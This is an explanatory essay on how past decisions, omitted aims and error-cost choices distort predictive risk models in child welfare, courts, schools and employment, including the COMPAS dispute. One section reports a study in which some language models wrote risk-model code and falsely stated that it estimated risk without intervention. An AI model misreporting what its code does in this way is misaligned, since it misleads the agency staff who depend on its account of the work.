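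Missing outcomes distort testing as well as training. The same paper cites a study of consumer lending in which disparities between groups looked notably smaller among approved applicants than among all applicants, the same pattern as in New York's police stops. Medical researchers know a version of this problem as "verification bias", which arises when only some patients receive the definitive test for a disease. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces it to work from 1983.

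Filling the gaps with a guess is worse still. In *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied 2,497 cardiac arrest patients. For 1,429 of them, doctors had withdrawn or limited life support, or another fatal condition had intervened, so nobody knows whether they would have regained consciousness. Some earlier models counted all such patients as failures to recover. A model trained that way mostly learns to predict when doctors withdrew or limited life support. The rent office would make the same mistake if it recorded "no overpayment" for every application that its investigators never opened.

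### Estimating the risk without help

The simplest remedy for decision dependence is to train only on untreated cases. In the first example, the developers would set aside the 80 families the agency helped and learn from the other 20, which gives the correct 40%. In symbols:

$$E[Y(0) \mid X] = E[Y(0) \mid X, T=0] = E[Y \mid X, T=0]$$

The first step assumes that, without help, treated families would have fared the same as untreated families with the same recorded facts. The second step holds because an untreated family's recorded outcome is its outcome without help.

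Inverse-propensity weighting is another way to estimate the same target. The developers estimate the chance that a case with facts X went untreated, written p₀(X), then give each untreated case a weight of 1/p₀(X) and each treated case a weight of zero. Here p₀(X) is 0.2, so each of the 20 untreated families counts as five, and the 8 that came to harm count as 40 out of 100. Weighting doesn't change the harm rate when the families are identical, but a real model covers many kinds of family, and the untreated ones are mostly those that looked safe. Weighting corrects for this by restoring the original mix. It isn't always needed. Coston, Mishler and colleagues tried it on the hotline data and saw no improvement, probably because they had plenty of data and a flexible model.

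The same remedies can work for selective labels, but only if the agency can observe the outcome under the decision it is asking about. A judge wants to know the risk if a defendant goes free, and the court has outcomes for defendants who went free. But a child-protection agency that wants to know the risk if it does not investigate needs to predict something other than removals, because it observes removals only after investigating.

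Both methods also assume that helping one family does not change another's outcome, which is usually reasonable for hotline calls. They depend more heavily on two other assumptions.

One is that there is no unmeasured confounding, which means the data include everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome. Suppose the call workers chose which school-reported families to investigate partly by how frightened the caller sounded, and nobody recorded this. The 80 families might then have had a 60% risk without help. The true average would be 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 40%, or 56%, but both remedies would still give 40%. No test on the agency's own records can rule this out. Coston, Mishler and colleagues consider the assumption plausible for the hotline because their data held most of what call workers see. The assumption is harder to accept in a courtroom, where a judge watches how the defendant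 behaves.

The other assumption, overlap, is that every kind of case had some chance of going untreated. If the agency always investigates families with a previous removal, it has no untreated families of that kind to learn from. If it leaves only two in a hundred alone, each of those two has to represent 50 families. Coston, Mishler and colleagues suggest dropping cases in which the decision was nearly certain, since staff already know what to do with them. That is sensible unless the agency wants to reconsider its practice, because those are the cases it knows least about. Good staff can make the problem worse if they decide consistently, because they leave fewer exceptions in the data. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that standard corrections for biased samples often fail under selective labels even when every relevant factor is measured.

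### What to do when the assumptions fail

An agency that doubts these assumptions can report a range instead of a single figure. With no assumptions at all, the risk for the school-reported families ranges from 8%, if none of the 80 helped families would have come to harm without help, to 88%, if all of them would have.

*Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) narrows such ranges by assuming a limit on how much treated and untreated cases with the same recorded facts can differ. Suppose the agency is confident that the helped families' risk without help was between 40% and 60%. The overall risk is then between 40% and 56%. Even the lower end is twice the neighbour-reported families' 20%, so the agency knows whom to visit first.

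The limit assumed for unmeasured confounding can change the conclusion. Rambachan and colleagues examined personal loan applications to a large Australian bank. An analysis that ignored unmeasured confounding suggested that a credit score was more accurate for applicants with higher incomes. The researchers calculated how strong the confounding would have to be for that gap to disappear. People who know the bank can then judge whether confounding that strong is likely.

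*The Selective Labels Problem* proposes a method called contraction, which uses differences in leniency between decision-makers to evaluate a model. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80 of 100 similar ones. The researchers take the lenient judge's 90, remove the 10 that the model scores as riskiest, as if they had been detained, and compare misconduct among the remaining 80 with misconduct among the strict judge's 80. Everyone compared was released, so the researchers know their outcomes, even if the judges relied on unrecorded information. The method needs judges who receive comparable cases, and it cannot assess a model that would release more people than the most lenient judge does.

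*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D’Amour, 2025) explains why that limit is hard to overcome. If a model would approve 50 loans that the bank's officers refused, anywhere from none to all 50 might default, and the uncertainty grows with the number of such cases. A randomised trial in which some officers see the model's advice and others don't can reduce this uncertainty but not eliminate it.

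Experts can also estimate the missing outcomes. In the study by Shen and colleagues, three to five clinicians reviewed each uncertain patient and estimated how likely the patient would have been to recover. Models that ranked the other patients about equally well gave these patients quite different probabilities, a difference that ordinary testing would have missed. Bringing a model closer to the clinicians' estimates generally made it less accurate for patients with known outcomes. The researchers treat the estimates as informed opinion rather than fact, and an agency that asked its caseworkers for similar estimates should do the same.

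### Models that AI systems build

Agencies can increasingly ask a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots and coding assistants, to write the code for a risk model. Zhang and Coston tested whether these language models account for decision dependence. They chose this problem partly because it has a concrete fix that a reviewer can look for in the code.

They tested 11 language models from OpenAI and Anthropic, six in August 2026 and five newer ones that September. They asked each for code to predict repeat reports for a child-welfare agency, the cost of patients' care for a health system, and job seekers' earnings for an employment service. Each request described the data and showed ten example rows. The prompt had seven versions. One gave no guidance, and three explained in everyday language how decisions affect outcomes, with increasing detail about the target. The other three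 gave the target and its key assumption in symbols, the procedure (train only on untreated cases), or all of these together. Each language model answered each version 30 times per dataset.

The table gives the share of responses with code that correctly estimated the outcome without intervention, for three of the seven versions.

| Guidance in the prompt | Language models | Child welfare | Employment | Healthcare |
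|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Older | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| None | Newer | 23% | 78% | 2% |
| Basic description of the setting | Older | 51% | 51% | 57% |
| Basic description of the setting | Newer | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Target, assumption and procedure | Older | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| Target, assumption and procedure | Newer | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Zhang and Coston suspect that the employment results are better because the data come from a job-training study that is famous in research on cause and effect and may have appeared in the language models' training data.

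Without guidance, the newer models mentioned the problem but did not fix it in 57% of child-welfare responses, 40% of healthcare responses and 14% of employment responses. GPT-6 Astra described the problem in 28 of its 30 child-welfare responses and fixed it in none, while Claude Opus 5.5 fixed it in 24. Many of the responses that mentioned the problem without fixing it did warn that the code did not estimate outcomes without intervention. This warning appeared in 63 of 86 such responses in child welfare and all 21 in employment, but only 25 of 60 in healthcare.

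The child-welfare prompt specified that the scores would inform future screening decisions, so a competent statistician would have asked about the effect of past ones. In the language models' defense, the literal request was for a model of repeat reports, and code that predicts repeat reports satisfies it. Many agencies will word their requests similarly.

The near-perfect results with a basic description are less reassuring than they look, because the child-welfare description already hinted at the problem. It stated that outcomes might differ between investigated and uninvestigated cases because screening "may have protective effects", which only someone who already knows about decision dependence is likely to write. An agency therefore needs someone who understands the problem before it sends the request, and it can't count on the language model to supply that understanding.

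Even correct code may use a method that does not suit the agency's data. When the prompt simply told the language models to train on untreated cases, nearly all of them did, but only 2% of the correct responses from the older models and 21% from the newer ones named any assumption that the method needs. An official could receive working code without any warning that it fails if call workers acted on information they never recorded.

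Zhang and Coston advise agencies to write down the target, the past decision, the training cases and the assumptions, and then to check which column the code predicts, which rows it learns from, how it weights them and how it produces a score. They don't recommend relying on the accompanying explanation. Some responses from older models wrongly stated that the code had estimated the risk without intervention. This happened in 8% of responses when the models were given a description of the setting and in 4% when they were given no guidance. It was rare among the newer models. Human review may be a weaker check than it sounds. Zhang and Coston cite a randomised study by Anthropic in which expert analysts followed their AI agent's randomly assigned preferences in 86% of choices, such as which outcome measure or comparison method to use.

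The study did not test many aspects of real practice. The researchers judged the code without running it, mostly by having another language model score it, although one researcher checked a sample of 105 responses from newer models and agreed with the code scores in 104. The child-welfare and healthcare records were synthetic. Each request was a single message, whereas an analyst would usually go back and forth with the model. The researchers did not measure whether agency staff would catch the errors or whether the recommended checks help. The study also covers only one kind of mistake. In the healthcare setting, code that handled past enrolment perfectly would still have predicted the cost of care, which is a flawed proxy for illness.

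## Aims that the prediction leaves out

A defendant held before trial may lose a job or leave a child with no adult at home. A court's risk model usually predicts something narrower, such as whether the defendant would miss a hearing, and its developers judge it on that outcome. Even if they have chosen a sound target and accounted for past decisions, an improvement in the predicted outcome can hide worse results on the others. Jon Kleinberg and co-authors, who studied bail decisions in New York City, named this problem omitted payoff bias.

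### A more accurate model with a worse result

One can write the value of a way of making decisions, *d*, as a weighted sum of the outcomes it leads to:

$$V(d) = w_1 O_1(d) + w_2 O_2(d) + \dots + w_K O_K(d)$$

Each *O* is the amount of one outcome, and each *w* is that outcome's importance, which is negative for a harm. Developers who train and test a model on only the first outcome learn nothing about the rest of the sum.

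Suppose a court can detain 20 of 100 defendants and has a choice of two models. Model A has one extra input, whether the defendant is raising a child alone. Lone parents miss more hearings because they can't find childcare, so this input improves the predictions, but using it also leads the court to jail more lone parents.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Detained defendants who would have missed a hearing | 16 | 13 |
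| Detained defendants who are raising a child alone | 10 | 2 |
| Value if a prevented miss counts +1 and a detained lone parent −1 | 6 | 11 |

Model A is more accurate, but the court does better with model B. The court can conclude this without agreeing on exact weights. If detaining a lone parent is *w* times as bad as a missed hearing, model A is better only when 16 − 10*w* is greater than 13 − 2*w*, so *w* must be below 3/8, and few judges would put it that low. A crèche at the courthouse might do better than either model, but a ranking of defendants wouldn't show that. Wang and colleagues make a similar complaint about criminal justice, where prediction lends itself more easily to locking people up than to rehabilitating them or helping them get to court.

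Omitted payoff bias also distorts comparisons between models and people. A judge who knowingly releases a risky defendant for the sake of a child looks incompetent if researchers count only missed hearings. To address this bias, Kleinberg and co-authors checked whether their model's gains on crime had to come at the expense of racial equality, and found that they did not. But such checks are possible only for recorded outcomes, and courts seldom record what happens to a defendant's children. Where the law requires judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, a model of misconduct fits the court's official aim, but the defendant's family still bears the other consequences.

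People sometimes notice before deployment that a prediction leaves out an aim. Wang and colleagues describe a proposal to allocate donor kidneys by how long each patient would live after a transplant. Patients whose kidneys failed while they were young would have had a better chance of a transplant, which would have given people with kidney disease a reason to take less care of themselves. This incentive could be identified without running the model, and it was one of the reasons the proposal failed.

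An agency could build the other aims into the score, but Liu and colleagues cite a warning by Cowgill and Stevenson that frontline staff who disagree with the built-in preferences may then ignore the score altogether. The agency can avoid this by keeping the score as a plain prediction and letting staff weigh the other aims when they make a decision, if they have the time and information to do so.

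### Accurate predictions of dropout in Wisconsin

Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System ranked pupils well, but it is still unclear whether it helped any of them. The state's education department ran it from 2012 to 2023, using more than 40 facts about each middle-school pupil and their surroundings to estimate the pupil's chance of graduating from high school on time. The department wanted to raise graduation rates and narrow a wide racial gap. In 2019–20, over 94% of White pupils graduated on time, compared with 75% of Black pupils.

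Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, followed about 215,000 pupils who had received a risk score in eighth grade, at about age 13. The scores predicted on-time graduation with an AUC of 0.80. Nearly 97% of pupils labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of those labelled moderate-risk and fewer than 70% of those labelled high-risk.

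The scores underestimated pupils' chances of graduating, especially for White pupils. In groups where 80% of pupils graduated, White pupils had scores of around 35% and non-White pupils around 60%. A school that helped pupils with the lowest scores first would therefore reach White pupils before non-White pupils who were just as likely to drop out. This conflicts with the department's aim of narrowing the gap, although Perdomo and colleagues could not tell whether it widened the gap.

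To find out whether the system raised graduation rates, the researchers used a regression discontinuity design, which compares pupils just above and just below the cutoff between two labels. A pupil got the high-risk label if the score, plus a margin of about three points, was below 78.5%. Pupils close to this cutoff were nearly identical apart from the label, so a jump in graduation rates there would be an effect of the label. The high-risk label appeared to raise the chance of graduating by 4.8 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −2 to 11.6, so the true effect could be zero. The estimate also comes from only 1,888 pupils near the cutoff, so it doesn't show what the label did for a pupil with a score of 30%.

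The scores could help pupils only if schools acted on them. The department advised schools to attend to high-risk pupils first, and about two-thirds of districts looked at the scores at least once a year. But Liu and colleagues note that schools had no set guidance on how to act on a score, and that nobody systematically recorded what help pupils received. So if the label had no effect, we can't tell from the records whether schools offered no help or offered help that failed.

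### What a list of schools could have done

Perdomo and colleagues then asked whether schools needed individual scores. They trained one model on every input and another only on facts about schools and districts, such as class sizes, budgets and local incomes. Each model picked out the 11% of pupils with the lowest predicted chance of graduating, the same share that the department labelled high-risk. Of the pupils the full model picked, 61% graduated, compared with 68% of those picked by the model that used only school and district facts.

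The full model was better at finding future dropouts, but the difference may not matter for deciding whom to help. Wisconsin has about 65,000 pupils in each grade, so 11% of a grade is roughly 7,150 pupils. If help raises the chance of graduating by five percentage points for anyone who isn't already almost certain to graduate, about 360 more pupils graduate whichever list the schools use.

That conclusion depends on help working equally well for both groups, which differ in other ways. Pupils on the full model's list had worse attendance and test scores, and 63% were boys, compared with 52.5% on the school-based list. Perdomo and colleagues suggest that pupils on the school-based list may be easier to help because they are closer to graduating, which is plausible but untested. The school-based list also leaves out struggling pupils in good districts. About 10% of pupils in the test data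 were missing from it even though the full model gave them less than a 90% chance of graduating.

Officials can use the simpler list to choose measures that no individual score would lead to, such as smaller classes or better buildings. Five of Wisconsin's more than 500 high schools account for 10% of its dropouts. Perdomo told The Markup (2023), a news site that investigates technology, that targeting whole schools was a much more practical way to raise graduation rates. The result depends on how segregated Wisconsin is, and the researchers warn against assuming that it holds in a place like New York City.

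A list of schools might also spare pupils a personal label, a harm that neither the AUC nor the graduation rate measures. Former pupils raised this concern in The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023). Kennise Perry, who went to school in Milwaukee and thought she had probably counted as high-risk, objected that "you're already labeling them". She credited her own success to people who had given her a second chance.

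### Ranking by need and ranking by benefit

The people most in need are not always the ones the available help would benefit most. Wang and colleagues give the example of a student who is likely to drop out because of a planned move to another city. Suppose a school has 100 tutoring places and two groups of 100 pupils. Each pupil in the first group has a 40% risk of leaving, mostly because their families are moving, and tutoring would lower it to 38%. Each pupil in the second has a 25% risk because they are failing mathematics, and tutoring would lower it to 10%. Ranking pupils by risk would prevent two departures, while ranking them by benefit would prevent 15.

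In the notation used for the child-protection example, with *Y* now standing for dropping out, the two rankings use different quantities:

$$\text{need} = E[Y(0) \mid X] \qquad \text{benefit} = E[Y(0) - Y(1) \mid X]$$

An agency can get the first quantity by correcting for past decisions. To get the second, it also has to know how similar people fared with help, which it can't know if nobody recorded the help, as in Wisconsin.

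Kleinberg and co-authors argued that prediction alone is enough for many policy problems. Their example was deciding whether to carry an umbrella, which requires knowing only the chance of rain. Wang and colleagues reply that they found no real case like this among the tools they examined. They may be overstating the problem, because ranking by need is good enough if help works about equally well for everyone who might need it. Perdomo and colleagues rely on that assumption. An agency should still check it, because the help offered may not address every cause of need. Tutoring, for example, won't stop a student's family from moving.

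Liu and colleagues propose that agencies treat a new model as a change of policy and study the whole chain from prediction to decision to outcome. The trials that they and Perdomo and colleagues cite support this proposal. Georgia State University ran a six-year randomised trial of an advising programme that used student data, and graduation rates rose by seven percentage points. In an American government trial, about half of 73 schools received an early-warning system. After a year, slightly fewer pupils in those schools were chronically absent, but the system had no effect on suspensions or low grades, and schools had struggled to put it into practice. In a pilot at an employment service, caseworkers who saw a tool's suggestions for each jobseeker mostly ignored them. The Georgia State programme, the most successful of these projects, combined predictions with a definite plan for helping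 people, but the trial tested the data and the advisers together, so it doesn't show how much the predictions contributed.

### Better predictions or more capacity

An agency may decide to help the people in most need even if others would benefit more. It can reach more of them by improving its model or by hiring staff to see more people. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, compared the two. Let *F* be the share of the worst-off whom the agency finds. It depends on α, the share of the population that staff can see, and on *R*², the share of the variation in outcomes that the model explains. The prediction-access ratio (PAR) divides the gain from a little more capacity by the gain from slightly better predictions:

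$$\text{PAR} = \frac{F(\alpha + \Delta, R^2) - F(\alpha, R^2)}{F(\alpha, R^2 + \Delta) - F(\alpha, R^2)}$$

If the ratio is 2, the agency would find twice as many additional people by adding capacity as by using the better model, so it should add capacity unless that costs more than twice as much.

In a simplified mathematical model, the researchers found that expanding capacity usually helps more than improving prediction in the conditions most programmes face, where predictions are moderately good and staff can see no more people than are in need. Better prediction helps more when the existing scores are close to guesswork, or when they are almost perfect and capacity matches need, a point few agencies will ever reach. If staff can see only a tiny share of the population, expanding capacity should come first almost regardless of how accurate the scores are.

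The researchers tested these results on German employment records covering about 274,500 jobseekers. Their model explained 15% of the variation in how long people stayed unemployed, which is typical for such predictions. About 15% of periods of unemployment lasted more than a year, so an office with 10,000 new jobseekers would want to identify the roughly 1,500 who would be unemployed that long.

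| Jobseekers whom staff can see | Long-term unemployed found | Share of all 1,500 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 420 | 28% |
| 2,500 | 840 | 56% |
| About 4,000 | 1,125 | 75% |

A decision tree that fits on one sheet of paper found only 1% to 8% fewer of the worst-off than the complex model. An office could make up the difference by seeing a few more people, and its caseworkers could understand the tree.

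The study compares a one-point increase in capacity with a one-point increase in *R*², but this comparison is arbitrary until costs are included. Salaries recur every year, while an agency might pay for a better model once. The study therefore reports the ratio without costs, and its main conclusions held when better prediction was four times cheaper. A more serious limit is the assumption that flagging someone who doesn't need help does no harm. That is reasonable for an offer of job counselling, but if a flag leads to an investigation, extra capacity also means that more families are investigated needlessly. The measure also doesn't include whether the counselling gets anyone a job.

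### Two meanings of risk in English social care

Staff may have aims that the developers never heard about. *A Human-Centered Approach to Aligning Risk Constructs in Machine Learning* (Reinmund, 2023) reports on five months of fieldwork at a social care organisation in England that was introducing a predictive risk model. The practitioners' ideas of risk differed from those in the model's design.

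Practitioners learn to treat risk as contextual, subjective and contingent. For an elderly man who has had two falls, risk is contextual because a steep staircase makes another fall more likely and a neighbour who calls in every day makes it less dangerous. It is subjective because he should have a say in what counts as a risk, and he may fear a care home more than a broken hip. It is contingent because a practitioner considers the danger in relation to something the service might do, such as fitting a handrail. The model in Reinmund's study treated a given risk as the same for everyone and assigned it without the person having a say.

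Reinmund gives this mismatch as one reason social care staff resist such models. Some of their resistance is statistically sound, though developers might dismiss it as a dislike of technology. A practitioner who asks "at risk if we do what?" is asking about the outcomes without and with intervention, *Y*(0) and *Y*(1), which a single score doesn't separate.

The study describes two remedies. Designers can explain the system better, or they can base its concepts on how practitioners work. Better explanations would help staff understand the score, but the score would still leave out the man's preference for staying at home. The second remedy goes further, but it may be hard to carry out because databases don't record what each client is afraid of. The study covers one organisation and does not settle whether practitioners or the model would be better at foreseeing harm, but it shows that an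 agency can learn about a conflict of aims by watching its staff for a few months.

### The case against predictive optimization

Wang and colleagues think problems like these are serious enough to cast doubt on a whole class of tools. They define predictive optimization as using machine learning to predict individuals' future outcomes and then make decisions about those individuals. This definition covers the court and child-welfare tools, but not software that applies rules officials wrote by hand or systems that forecast crime by area.

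"Against Predictive Optimization" lists seven flaws in using predictions about individuals to make decisions about them: the gap between prediction and intervention, the gap between the target and the intended outcome, training data that don't match the place of use, limits on how well anyone can predict people's lives, unequal errors between groups, decisions that people can't contest, and incentives to game the score. It cites a study that found that COMPAS, the pretrial tool, was no more accurate than people with little or no expertise in criminal justice, and that a model with two inputs did about as well as COMPAS did with 137.

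Developers justify these tools by claiming that they are accurate, fair and efficient. Wang and colleagues argue that the flaws undercut those claims. For example, a proper appeals process takes up the staff time that the tool was supposed to save. They also argue that the flaws come from the ordinary steps of building a model, so new tools will tend to have them too, and technical repairs won't remove them. Because an agency that exercises power over people must at least deliver what it promised, they conclude that we should presume such tools illegitimate until their developers show otherwise. The abstract of the 2024 journal version states the thesis differently, saying that the tools fail on their own terms.

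"Against Predictive Optimization" draws on 387 articles, reports and web pages, which yielded 47 possible examples, and studies eight important ones. It reports some evidence of all seven flaws in all eight tools, but for 34 of the 56 combinations the evidence is only partial, meaning that it comes from a similar tool or from the paper's own analysis. The paper attributes this largely to company secrecy, probably correctly. Still, many of the examples came from news coverage, and journalists write more about tools that go wrong. The eight cases therefore show that the flaws are common in prominent tools, but they are weaker evidence that a new tool will fail.

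Wang and colleagues show how strange the practice is by imagining a state that replaces its minimum driving age with a prediction of each teenager's chance of an accident. Wealth and neighbourhood predict accidents, so families move house to improve their scores, and teenagers who fail have no idea why. Most readers will agree that this is a bad idea, but the state already had a simple rule that treated all teenagers alike. Courts and child-welfare agencies have to judge people one at a time, with or without a model, so we need to know how well they do it.

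### Holding human decisions to the same standard

Judges in New York City release White defendants more often than Black defendants. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2021) uses the courts' almost random assignment of cases to judges to show that differences in the risk of misconduct could not explain two-thirds of this gap. Judges were therefore treating Black and White defendants differently even when their risk was the same. The economist Ashesh Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of the city's judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct (Courthouse News, *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*).

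Both results use misconduct to evaluate judges' decisions, so omitted payoff bias could affect them too. A judge who releases a lone parent despite a high risk of misconduct may have predicted that risk accurately but released the parent for another reason. Any estimate of judges' mistakes therefore needs assumptions about what they were trying to achieve. But unrecorded compassion could explain away a gap of that size only if there were a great deal of it and it differed by race.

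This reply shows that an agency can't make its decisions fair just by switching off a model. It doesn't justify any particular model, though, because a court with biased judges could buy a tool that makes things worse, or one that the same judges override when it suits them. Wang and colleagues already concede part of the point. They describe human judgement as noisy, costly and biased, and they accept that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative, including shutting it down, would either keep the flaws or cause other serious harm. The remaining dispute is mostly about who has to compare the system with its alternatives.

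When a tool is used for detention or child-abuse investigations, the agency should have to show that it works better than the alternatives, because the people affected can't go elsewhere and the agency holds the records and chose the tool. Wang and colleagues would also require less evidence where a decision offers an opportunity or the stakes are low, which seems right. The comparison should include unaided staff and simpler methods, such as fixed priority categories or a lottery among everyone who qualifies. In Wisconsin, where a flag was supposed to lead to extra help, the department could have used data it already had to compare its scores with a list of struggling schools.

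## Disagreement over the cost of errors

An agency that has settled its target and aims still has to decide how high a score must be before anyone acts on it. A lower cut-off catches more real cases but also flags more people without cause. The agency can't choose the cut-off from data alone, because the choice depends on how bad each kind of mistake is, and the agency and the people it scores often disagree about that.

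### The value judgement in a cut-off

Suppose a child-protection agency is deciding whether to investigate a family in which the risk of serious harm is *r*. Let *c*<sub>F</sub> be the cost of a false flag, which here means investigating a family where no child would come to harm, and let *c*<sub>M</sub> be the cost of a missed case. If the agency investigates, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − *r*, so the expected cost is (1 − *r*)*c*<sub>F</sub>. If it does nothing, the expected cost is *r* × *c*<sub>M</sub>. Investigating is the better choice when

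$$(1-r)\,c_F < r\,c_M \quad\text{or, rearranged,}\quad r > \frac{c_F}{c_F + c_M}$$

The cut-off for investigating a family depends only on how bad a missed case is relative to a false flag. An agency that considers a missed case nine times worse should investigate when the score is above 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. A family that considers the two equally bad would set the cut-off at 50%. If the family's score is 30%, the agency will readily decide to investigate and the parents will consider it an unjustified intrusion, even if nobody disputes the score.

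The rule can also be used in reverse, to work out the relative weight of the two errors from a cut-off. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were 20% or more, but not if it were lower. He is treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. Similarly, the rent office's cut-off of 13% implies that a missed overpayment is about 6.7 times as bad as a false flag. That ratio resulted from the office having enough investigators for 1,000 files, not from anyone choosing it, and it would rise if the office hired more.

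*Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) traces the formal use of such cut-offs in medicine to work by Pauker and Kassirer in 1975. It cites an American guideline that recommends considering a preventive drug when a woman's five-year risk of invasive breast cancer is above 1.66%, which implies a ratio of about 59 to 1 under the rule. *Evaluating clinical utility of multi-category outcome risk prediction models* accepts that patients and clinicians may have different cut-offs for the same decision, and a woman who weighs the errors differently can refuse the drug. A family can't refuse an investigation in the same way, so the agency's ratio applies even if the family disagrees with it.

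An agency that is unsure of its cost ratio can at least show how much its decisions depend on it. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026), a study of how to allocate donated kidneys, fixed seven cost ratios in advance, from 0.1 (a cut-off of 91%) to 9 (a cut-off of 10%).

### What the rule assumes

The rule works only if the predicted probability is right. If a model's scores are half the true risk, a cut-off of 10% leads to action only when the true risk reaches 20%. Past decisions can also make scores too low. The school-reported families in the earlier example had a score of 16% but a 40% risk without help, so an agency with a cut-off of 20% would not have acted. Dominitz and Manski show that the best cut-off for a correct model may not be the best for a model that is wrong in this way.

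The cost of each mistake also has to be measured against the correct decision in the same case. For a family in danger, *c*<sub>M</sub> is the extra harm from leaving the family alone instead of investigating. If investigations do no good, *c*<sub>M</sub> is zero and the agency should investigate nobody, however high the risk. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, makes it a condition of the rule that a wrong decision costs more than the right one.

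A single cut-off is right only if the costs of errors are the same for everyone. In Elkan's example, a bank loses the full amount of any fraudulent card payment it approves, so it should refuse large payments more readily than small ones. At the rent office, a six-week delay is an inconvenience for an applicant with savings but could lead to eviction for one without. The rule would give the applicant without savings a higher cut-off, though most agencies use the same cut-off for everyone.

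### How Philadelphia chose a ratio

Few agencies have stated their ratio openly. Philadelphia's probation department did, when it worked with university researchers on a model that predicts whether someone starting probation will be charged with a serious offence, such as murder or robbery, within two years. People labelled high-risk get the closest supervision. Barnes and Hyatt (2012), in *Classifying Adult Probationers by Forecasting Future Offending*, report that the department's leaders first judged one missed serious offender to be as bad as ten false flags. A model built on that ratio flagged far more people than the department could closely supervise, which was about 15% of cases. After several attempts, the leaders settled on a ratio of 2.6 false flags to one missed offender.

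The staffing limit affected the ratio and also helped determine what counted as a serious risk. Barnes and Hyatt explain that including burglary in the target, or predicting over five years instead of two, would have made the high-risk group too large.

Ritter (2013), in *Predicting Recidivism Risk*, reports the researchers' view that agency leaders must choose the ratio because they have to live with the consequences of errors. Leaders are better placed to choose than statisticians, but errors affect probationers too. Barnes and Hyatt describe wrongly flagging a probationer mainly as a waste of the department's resources. A probationer who loses shifts to attend extra appointments would count other harms too.

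The figure of 2.6 is also easy to misread. It is the number of false flags in the data used to build the final model (11,700) divided by the number of missed cases (4,468). It is therefore a ratio of total errors, while the cut-off rule concerns the costs of a decision about one more person. The two ratios can be very different. The rent office has 700 false flags and 200 missed cases, a ratio of 3.5, but its cut-off implies a cost ratio of 6.7. Researchers have nonetheless treated the Philadelphia figure as an estimate of relative cost. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, cites such estimates for criminal justice, ranging from 2.6 to more than 15.

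The rarer an outcome is, the worse a missed case must be, relative to a false alarm, to justify acting on a prediction. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) takes the accuracy of COMPAS, the pretrial tool, at predicting violent reoffending and applies it to places where such offences are less common. At a base rate of 17.3%, as in the original data, 47% of flags are correct. At 2%, which is more typical of violent arrests before trial, only 8% are correct, and a court would detain 12.5 people for each offence it prevented. To prefer detaining everyone flagged to detaining none of them, the court would have to consider a missed violent offence at least 11.5 times as bad as a needless detention. Some people would accept that ratio, but a court should have to state that it does.

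### The dispute over COMPAS

In May 2016 ProPublica, an American investigative news organisation, reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Its reporters had obtained the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and checked who was arrested again within two years. COMPAS gives scores from 1 to 10, and the reporters counted anyone above 4 (a "medium" or "high" score) as flagged. The table uses the counts in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. The missed rate is the share of people arrested again within two years whom the model did not flag.

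| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 1,901 of 3,696 (51%) | 966 of 2,454 (39%) |
| False-flag rate | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| Missed rate | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Share of flags that were correct | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

Among defendants who were not arrested again, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as White defendants to have been flagged. Differences in criminal history explain only part of this gap. Chouldechova found that Black defendants in this group had 2.6 times the odds of being flagged, and still had 1.7 times the odds after adjusting for age, sex, previous offences and the seriousness of the charge.

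Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, replied that the tool was unbiased because a flag was about equally likely to be correct for both races. The last row of the table supports this. The positive predictive value (PPV), which is the share of flags that are correct, was slightly higher for Black defendants. Northpointe said ProPublica's error rates were of "no practical use to a practitioner in a criminal justice agency". A judge sees a score without knowing what the defendant will do, so the judge can use the PPV but not the false-flag rate.

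ProPublica stood by its findings and quoted the statistician Andrew Gelman, who said that the scores might be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective, but "from the perspective of a criminal defendant it could be biased". The same article confuses the two measures. It states that ProPublica found 45% of higher-risk Black defendants misclassified, compared with 23% of White defendants, but those figures are the percentages of defendants not arrested again who had been labelled higher risk. Among all defendants labelled higher risk, 37% of Black defendants and 41% of White defendants were misclassified, so White defendants have the slightly stronger complaint on that measure.

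*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that the reporters had mistakenly kept too many reoffenders in their two-year sample, which raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting this lowers the PPV but hardly changes the false-flag and missed rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

### Why both sides could be right

Chouldechova showed that the two sides' figures have to conflict. If *p* is a group's base rate, then

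$$\text{false-flag rate} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \times (1-\text{missed rate})$$

This is an identity, so it holds for any set of flags, whether a model or a judge produced them. For example, suppose two groups of 1,000 people have base rates of 50% and 30%, and both have a PPV of 70% and a miss rate of 30%.

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| People with the outcome | 500 | 300 |
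| Correct flags (70% of them) | 350 | 210 |
| False flags (3 for every 7 correct) | 150 | 90 |
| People without the outcome | 500 | 700 |
| False-flag rate | 30% | 13% |

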